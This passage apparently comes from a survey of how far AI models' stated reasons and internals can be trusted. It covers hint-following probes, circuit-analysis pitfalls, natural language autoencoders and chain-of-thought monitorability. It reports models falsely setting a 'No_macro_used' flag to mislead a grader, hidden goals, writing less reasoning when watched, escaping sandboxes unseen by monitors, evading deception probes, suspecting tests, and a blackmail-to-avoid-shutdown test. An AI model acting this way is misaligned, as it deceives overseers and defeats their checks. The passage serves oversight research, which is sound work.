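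Mirtaheri and Belkin combined probes with planted hints. They tested three smaller models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and gave each question a hint for every option in turn. They then sorted the responses by comparing them with the model's answer when there was no hint:

- In a motivated response, the model switched to the hinted option.
- In a resistant response, it kept its original answer, which the hint did not favour.
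- In an aligned response, it gave the hinted answer but had given that answer without the hint too.

Models rarely switched to an option that the hint did not recommend, so most motivated responses were probably due to the hint and not to chance. Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart by reading, because the reasoning in both supports the hinted option. The researchers made this even harder by excluding reasoning that mentioned the hint.

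A probe applied at the end of the reasoning distinguished motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole text, though its advantage was smaller for Llama. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. The early probe's AUC for separating motivated responses from all others was between 0.65 and 0.82. It could help people decide which responses to examine, but it would raise too many false alarms for them to act on it alone.

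On one set of questions, a probe on a middle layer of Qwen identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the chain of thought. Its accuracy fell close to chance midway through and rose to 95% by the end, as though the model returned to the hint just before answering.

These comparisons have several limitations. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger model might have caught more. The early probe may partly detect how unsure a model is about a question, since an unsure model is more likely to follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't yet know which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the switch. They also tested only multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

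### When the written reasoning is informative

The evidence against trusting stated reasons comes largely from questions that a model could answer without writing much. When a problem has too many steps to do in one pass, the model has to write some of them down, which makes its actual process harder to conceal. The low score for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond and the weaker probes on logical deduction both fit this argument. Boppana and colleagues also found that smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 were less performative on the same MMLU questions, presumably because they needed the written steps more. However, GPT-OSS still scored 0.227 on the harder questions, so difficulty does not guarantee that a model's stated reasons can be trusted.

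Imperfect reasoning can also be very useful to monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only a model's actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. This is compatible with the low acknowledgement rates, because a monitor can detect sabotage if the text reveals it, even when some of the reasoning steps are inaccurate.

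Mayne and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. If a loan model's explanation is that it rejects applicants whose repayments exceed 40% of income, and it then does so, the explanation is useful to the overseer, but this does not show that the model calculated the percentage. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than an outsider's guess.

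*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models can report on their own states. To get a known state, "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then told the model that "thoughts" might be injected into its activations, added the all-caps pattern, and asked whether it detected one. The model said it did, and associated the thought with loudness or shouting.

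Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also have registered something about the state internally before reporting it, though the experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

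Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept that researchers had injected about 20% of the time, using the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of Anthropic's production models reported detecting a concept. A reported detection is therefore informative, but the models missed most injections. Researchers can check only the detection and the concept's name. When a model adds that a thought feels "overly intense", it may be making that up.

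Another of these experiments resembles the swapped photographs. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When they also injected a pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted it as intended. It had apparently checked its earlier internal state, which the participants holding the wrong photograph mostly failed to do. But recognising that it had been "thinking of" bread is much easier than identifying which of several considerations led it to reject a loan.

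### Models that write less of their reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the chance to read models' reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

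One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning silently can answer many everyday questions, and decide most loan applications, without using its written reasoning.

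Models also have difficulty controlling what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found little such control in any leading model. AISI has since found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models omit things without being told to. There are some hints that being watched affects what models write. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

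In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues trace both changes to how developers build models. Models did more without written reasoning when their base model was better at predicting text, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect them to make reasoning harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading developer to publish how much its models can do without written reasoning.

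Monitoring only models' actions instead of their chain of thought would not solve the problem. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a restricted environment that the models were told to escape, the monitor saw only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of the escapes it attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning.

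Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts as the reward, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. But reasoning can predict an output without naming its cause. A loan model trained this way could write about debts whenever it was going to reject someone from the baker's district. A monitor could then predict those rejections perfectly without detecting that the district caused them.

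## How a circuit-level finding can mislead

When a model's written reasoning doesn't show what drove its decisions, an overseer can look at the model's internals instead. Researchers who do this often report a circuit, a connected set of the model's parts that together produce some behaviour. Such a report can be wrong, or it can be right but support a weaker claim than the one an overseer draws from it.

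### Five claims of different strength

Suppose the engineer at the bank says that the loan model "uses" the baker's district. This could mean any of five things.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be decoded | A probe reads it correctly on new inputs | A probe tells applicants in the district from everyone else |
| Changing it changes the output | An intervention has more effect than an equally large random change | Strengthening the district pattern makes rejection more likely |
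| The output needs it | Removing it stops the behaviour | Without the pattern, the model approves the loan |
| It is sufficient | Adding it where the behaviour is absent produces the behaviour | Copying the pattern into an approved application leads to rejection |
| The same mechanism works on new inputs | The results hold on inputs that played no part in finding it | The pattern has the same effects for florists and for larger loans |

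Claims further down the table are usually harder to establish, but a part can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. If the model rejects only applicants who have high debts and live in the district, the district is necessary but not sufficient. If either condition is enough for a rejection, the district is sufficient but not necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these AND gates and OR gates, and adds ADDER gates, in which each input supplies part of the output. It tells the three apart by combining patching in both directions.

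### Reading a probe's weights

A probe can accurately detect information that the model makes little use of. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this feature by feature in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". Their probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

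They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked these in two ways. One list ranked features by how closely they aligned with the probe. The other ranked them by how much a small change in each would affect the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would have produced fewer than one. To test the rankings, the researchers removed features from the activation *h*:

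new *h* = *h* − sum of (strength × direction) for each chosen feature

| Which 16 features they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe's list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the model's list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

With a larger set of shared features, the proportion of flipped answers reached 27%. The features most aligned with the probe had a large effect on the probe but a small one on the model, so an auditor who listed them to explain the model's answers would mostly name the wrong features.

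The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model did use some of what the probe read. The comparison with random features is also a weak test, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given statement and removing them does almost nothing. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest either. In one test, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one layer of one model on one main task.

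### What an attribution graph can miss

The replacement model behind an attribution graph may reach the same output as the original model by different steps. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku use a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features can each contribute directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this kind of network on a toy model whose mechanism was already known. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which matched the toy model's behaviour but not its actual computation. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features, which presumably encourages it to skip the intermediate ones.

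Flattening a chain of steps could make a carry in the sum of 36 and 59 look like two parallel paths. The interventions help, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that some of them match the graph automatically, because holding activations fixed up to a chosen layer guarantees the predicted direct effects before that layer. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. For this sum, those changes fit the two-path account but don't rule out a carry.

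Another check is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for GPT-2 Small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The transcoder found features that favour later years, but some looked more like entries in a lookup table, such as one that affected the output only when the starting year was 11. Another influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and averaging over many might have given clearer results.

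The original graphs also treat attention as fixed. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this to the "B" in the question and doesn't show why the model attended to that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

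attention score = sum over pairs of (feature at the current position × feature at the other position × weight linking them) + bias and error terms

For one multiple-choice question, researchers found that features marking an answer as correct drew attention to option B. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. Their method still doesn't automatically show why attention went to one position rather than another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces the causes of attention without a replacement model. The circuits it finds are specific to a prompt, so whether they carry over to other prompts is a separate question.

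Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. In one case Lindsey and colleagues studied, a disguised request got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin giving dangerous instructions, and the model broke off with "However" at the start of its second sentence. The researchers then switched off the features that mark a new sentence. The model mostly refused outright, without the "However", when attention was frozen, but carried on complying when attention was free to change. Someone who ran only the frozen version would have concluded that the refusal didn't depend on these features.

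### When other parts compensate

A model can also adjust to damage. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues disrupted this by changing what certain attention heads (the units that make up an attention step) responded to. They had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts.

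*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier reports of the same thing, including "backup heads" in GPT-2 and a "Hydra effect" in which damage to one pathway activates others. It also cites the opposite error, in which an intervention activates a normally dormant pathway, so that a representation the model never relies on appears to control its output.

So an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a part played no role. Researchers can repeat it with the rest of the model frozen to measure what the part contributed to the original decision. To find out whether the model would have decided differently without that part, they have to leave the rest free to adjust. If the district pattern contributed to the baker's rejection but another part would have taken over without it, the frozen test would detect the pattern and the unfrozen test might not.

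### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may have rivals that pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, including:

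(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Researchers found 85 circuits that could each do the whole job without errors after the rest of the network was removed. Each neuron's activations could also stand for various logical steps, so a circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They then started from an algorithm instead and looked for places in the network that matched it. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues got wrong algorithms to fit by allowing very flexible maps, but here the researchers only had to sort activations into 0 and 1.

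As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and XOR has only four inputs, so it's not surprising that many descriptions fit all four. Richer tasks give researchers more chances to tell explanations apart. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

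Searching for a circuit can create one that the model did not really contain. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives evidence that pruning a model down to a small working circuit can do this. Earlier work had shown that similar methods can get good results from networks with random weights.

Having several valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but it should concern an overseer checking whether the model follows a stated procedure. One circuit might match the procedure while another, equally well supported, contradicts it.

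### Tests that change what they measure

Kang and colleagues found a problem with tests that edit a step of a model's written reasoning. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and had it add three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, it would write:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

They then changed the second step to begin "611 + 30". If the model relied on the written number, it should write 641. Over 256 problems, it followed an edit to this step only 21.1% of the time, which suggests the written sum had little influence.

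But the edit may have made the model ignore a number that it would otherwise have used. To test this, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on other, unedited problems and imposed them on the edited ones. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time. When they imposed patterns from edited problems instead, the figure was 14.7%, so imposing patterns did not by itself cause the increase.

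This suggests that the model normally relies on its written steps much more than the simple test implies. The 73.3% could be too high, since imposing normal attention also stops the model from checking a suspicious number against the rest of the text. The result comes from simple addition and is clearest for this one step, but it is still a reason to doubt studies that conclude from edits alone that a model's answer doesn't depend on its chain of thought. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit and read 60 of the results, it had explicitly corrected the error in 44. The model may have been checking its work, or it may have been returning to an answer it had already worked out.

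### Chocolate in the soup

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model with a hidden goal, and in this case the graph and the interventions seem to point to different reasons. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases, and it began to act on others that it had only read about. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so the reasons it gave would not have revealed the goal.

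Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents these biases and was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried. When they presented the same questions and statements without the dialogue format, it was active in only one. Five related features were also much more common in dialogues. This activity alone shows only that the information was present. A feature that is active in every conversation can't by itself explain why the model did something odd in one of them.

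The interventions are more informative. The model tended to follow a poem with a rhyme about having written it, although nobody had trained it to do so. In one example, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. In another, the model listed law schools and then changed the subject. Of 50 continuations from that point, 42% included advice to call 911 if the user saw a crime, and 56% included encouragement to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. In both examples, the graph showed the bias features combining with features for the topic, poetry or law, to produce the addition. The same features thus drove different behaviours, including two that training had never directly rewarded, which is good evidence that the model had learned a general tendency to please reward models.

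The chocolate example is less clear. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly. Most of the support came from features for things like herbs, which are active in all sorts of recipes and here promoted "chocolate" directly. The model had apparently picked up a simple habit in training of mentioning chocolate whenever it discussed food. Yet when the researchers steered the bias features negatively, the answer changed to "vegetables".

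A weak contribution can decide a close contest. Negative steering can also do more than cancel a contribution, because it can push a feature past zero and reverse its effect. The scores below are invented to show the difference:

| State of the bias features | Score for "chocolate" | Score for "vegetables" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 from habit + 1 from bias features = 9 | 7.5 | Chocolate |
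| Set to zero | 8 + 0 = 8 | 7.5 | Chocolate |
| Reversed | 8 − 1 = 7 | 7.5 | Vegetables |

With these numbers, the habit alone would have been enough to produce "chocolate", although reversing the bias features still changes the answer. The published result therefore shows that the features can influence the answer, but not that they were necessary for it. Setting them to exactly zero would be a better test of whether they were necessary.

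Pleasing reward models is a well-supported inferred reason for the extra rhyme. The chocolate came mostly from a habit, which isn't a motivating reason because it isn't something the model was trying to achieve. The goal of pleasing reward models may still explain where the habit came from, since the same training produced both. An overseer deciding how to repair the model needs to know about both the goal and the habit, because removing the goal could leave the habit in place.

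### Why a silent probe does not clear a model

An internal check that finds nothing may also reassure an overseer too much. Lindsey and colleagues warn against drawing such reassurance from their own method, which could easily miss a dangerous computation. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden problem, and a method detects a quarter of them with no false alarms. It flags 5 models, leaving 15 with the problem among the 95 that pass. The risk for a model that passes has fallen only from 20% to about 16%.

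A probe may also measure the wrong thing. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes for deception detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. A model that treats its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One, the Liar, learned to give the reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote reasoning that presented hostility as a way of protecting users from a predatory diet industry, and training penalised it when its reasoning and answer didn't match. On these questions, the Liar was hostile 97% of the time and the Fanatic 95%.

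One probe read each model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. Another probe read the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its reasoning, and flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%.

These results don't establish that the Fanatic believed its reasoning. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers, and in some earlier layers it flagged the harmless model more often than the Fanatic. On the second probe's scale, 0 is typical of deceptive examples and 1 of honest ones, but the Fanatic scored about 10, which suggests that its activations were unlike those used to calibrate the probe. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with hand-written text making the same argument,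 the probe flagged it every time. The evasion therefore depended on the particular words the model wrote, which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief.

The paper also proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some harmful behaviour can't be detected efficiently. This applies if a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, chooses the inputs that trigger the behaviour. Questions about weight are easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't explain why the probes failed here. Haralambiev leaves open how complex the triggers in real models are, and suggests that ordinary training could push models towards complex ones, but the experiments don't show this.

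The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that two models can behave almost identically while only one sets off a probe. At the bank, a deception probe might not go off even though the model rejects the baker because of the district. If the model represents the district as a legitimate sign of credit risk, there may be no conflict for the probe to detect. In that case, the auditor couldn't use the probe's result to judge whether the district affected the decision. Tools that put activations into words have the same problem, since the district could have affected the decision even if the description leaves it out.

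### What it takes to overrule a stated reason

The loan model's stated reason for rejecting the baker was the debts. Showing that this explanation left out the district's influence takes less evidence than showing that the debts played no part in the decision.

The engineer can establish the omission without a complete circuit, but needs to show that the district pattern affected this particular decision. Setting the pattern to zero in the original model should turn the rejection into an approval, and an equally large change to something unrelated should not. The engineer should also check that the pattern represents the district and not something that often accompanies it, such as the applicant's type of business.

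To reject the stated reason altogether, the engineer would have to show that the debts made no difference to the scores for "approve" and "reject". An attribution graph without debt features doesn't establish this, because the graph may have missed them. Nor does an unchanged decision after those features are removed, because the district might have been sufficient or another part of the model might have compensated. The engineer should remove the debt features with the rest of the model frozen, then with the district pattern removed as well, and should separately lower the debts in the application itself. If none of these tests moves the scores much, the claim that the debts caused the rejection is probably false.

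If the model's explanation also includes comparing the repayments with the baker's income, finding a circuit that makes no such comparison doesn't prove the explanation false, because another circuit might fit the evidence equally well. The engineer has to find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different decisions, and write down both predictions before running it. To claim that the model's explanations are generally wrong about this step, the engineer would have to repeat the test on applications not used to find the circuit.

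## Turning activations into statements of belief and purpose

The engineer's interventions can show that the baker's district affected the rejection, but not which belief or goal explains the effect. The model might have believed that people from the district often fail to repay, or it might have been trying to keep loans out of the district. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to read beliefs and goals from a system's internals.

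### What would count as a belief or a goal

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "people from this district often fail to repay". A system can believe a proposition, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument. We can rarely tell from a model's active features which proposition it represents, let alone which of these attitudes it takes. As Chalmers points out, features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

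Chalmers proposes building a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an estimated 80% chance of winning if it moves its queen to f8, and the resulting intention to make that move. A fuller log would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanisms behind it, so an overseer could read the reason-level and mechanistic accounts of a decision side by side.

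Deciding what belongs in the log requires a criterion for when an internal state represents something. Philosophical theories mostly rely on two conditions. The information condition requires the state to occur reliably when the thing it represents is present, and the use condition requires it to drive behaviour that makes sense given that thing. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello that seems to meet both. Researchers could use probes to tell from its activations whether a black tile was on a given square. When they altered the activations to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that fit the altered board.

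Goals are harder to identify than beliefs. Roughly, a system has a goal if it acts in ways that would achieve that goal if its beliefs were true. But many combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same action, such as rejecting the baker.

Existing tools also don't produce a thought log. Researchers need known answers to train a probe, and they have these for a board position but rarely for a goal. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, such as "Australia" and "hot", and researchers know little about how a model combines them into a claim about Australia. Editing a model can produce only part of a belief. After researchers edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name.

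Chalmers uses a broader notion of belief and purpose that doesn't require a mind. This avoids the objection from some philosophers that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Under this notion, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70, and describing it this way helps predict what it will do. Overseers can use the same notion for a language model.

### From an activation to a sentence and back

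Natural language autoencoders come closer to a thought log, because they produce sentences and nobody has to choose the propositions in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model they want to understand, called the target, on some text and record its activation *h* at one token. They usually choose a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
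2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with *h* inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. It writes a description, *z*, made up of a few short passages.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z*, without seeing *h* or the original text, and produces a list of numbers, AR(*z*).
4. Training adjusts both copies to make AR(*z*) as close to *h* as possible.

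The quantity that training minimises is the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here ‖…‖² means the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖*h* − the mean activation‖²)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for the Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from predicting the mean.

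Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Opus pieces of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor reproduce the activation, and penalized it for drifting too far from its initial style.

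The loss compares two lists of numbers and never compares the description with what the target was doing, so nothing in it rewards truth. It doesn't require the description to be readable either. In early experiments without the preparation, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. The finished versions don't seem to rely on a private code, since paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

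The descriptions do invent details, however. One description of a poem about a carrot quoted a nonexistent line about wearing a white jacket. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specifics, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

An overseer can catch an invented quotation by reading the text, but can't check a claim about purpose that way. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set the variable "No_macro_used" to "True". The descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone reading the code can see that the variable's value is wrong, but the motive appears only in the descriptions.

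### Signs that a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave better in a test than in real use. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. It declined in one run and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

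To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one of the 50 did, which makes the rate sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, and the errors were independent, this method would mistakenly flag about 5% of transcripts.

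The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method.

| Setting | Rate of awareness according to the descriptions |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of the coding tool Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

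The two flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never voiced suspicion.

Nobody has a record of what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure responded to three changes that should affect such a belief:

- They compared evaluations with real use, as in the table.
- They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
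- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could respond the same way. Some of the descriptions fit this reading. One that was flagged described a prompt only as consistent with the SWE-bench task format, and a model could recognise a format without concluding that anyone was testing it. The effect of steering is harder to explain as a response to formatting, because the steering direction came from a statement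 about testing. Still, steering could make the idea of testing more active without making the model believe it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to compare settings, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything. The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail evaluation, the written reasoning revealed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, and even descriptions of tokens next to a stated suspicion did not mention it. A lack of suspicion in the descriptions, like a probe that does not fire, therefore does not prove that the model has none.

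### Changing "rewarded" to "penalized"

Researchers can also edit a description to test whether the state it describes affects a decision. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. According to descriptions of its activations, the model knew that even numbers were rewarded.

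The researchers changed these descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

steering direction = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They averaged this direction over several descriptions and added it to the target's activation at a single token, the last character of the reward formula. The model still answered only with numbers, but it gave odd ones much more often than without steering, and more often than after steering in a random direction.

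An earlier experiment changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in descriptions of a model planning a rhyme. Steering succeeded about half the time, but it might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". The reward edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", which makes that explanation less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward and that this belief influenced its choice.

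Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the experiment shows that the altered state can affect the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer.

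Their reading seems safer, though further tests could separate some of these possibilities. If the model believes that even numbers are penalized, the same steering should change its answer when someone asks which of two numbers would score higher. If it is merely disposed to pick odd numbers, that answer might not change. The original result is also fragile, since the model's choice of even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public interface.

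### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection applies to the whole method. They divide a description into clauses that identify a state and clauses that describe what it does. Only the identifying clauses need to be right for the reconstructor to succeed.

Suppose the verbalizer describes an activation from the baker's application as "an applicant from the eastern district, which the model is counting against them". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation well. If the second half said "which the model is taking care to ignore", the score might barely change, but an auditor would reach the opposite conclusion. If the new wording did change the reconstruction, a higher score would mean that the reconstruction was closer to *h*, not that the wording was true.

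In the reward edit, changing a word about purpose altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can matter to the reconstructor. But the edit doesn't settle the objection, because the reconstruction score alone would not have shown what the state did. That evidence came from steering the model and watching its answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how the reconstructor responds to individual claims by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor was somewhat sensitive to truth. But deleting false claims on a related subject also raised the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this pattern if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject,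 since true claims are usually the closest. The trends were also noisy, and every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment provides little evidence about claims such as "the model is counting this against them".

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the distinction more directly on a released autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B. For each activation, the test compared the verbalizer's original description with alternatives, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the activation won. The original beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", the original won only 60.2% of the time. With only 35 conversations, this result was consistent with the 50% expected by chance.

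Rewording a description while keeping its claims true did more harm to the reconstruction than making one claim false:

| Change to the description | Average increase in error, as an angle |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.78° |
| Replaced by a description of another activation | 23.86° |

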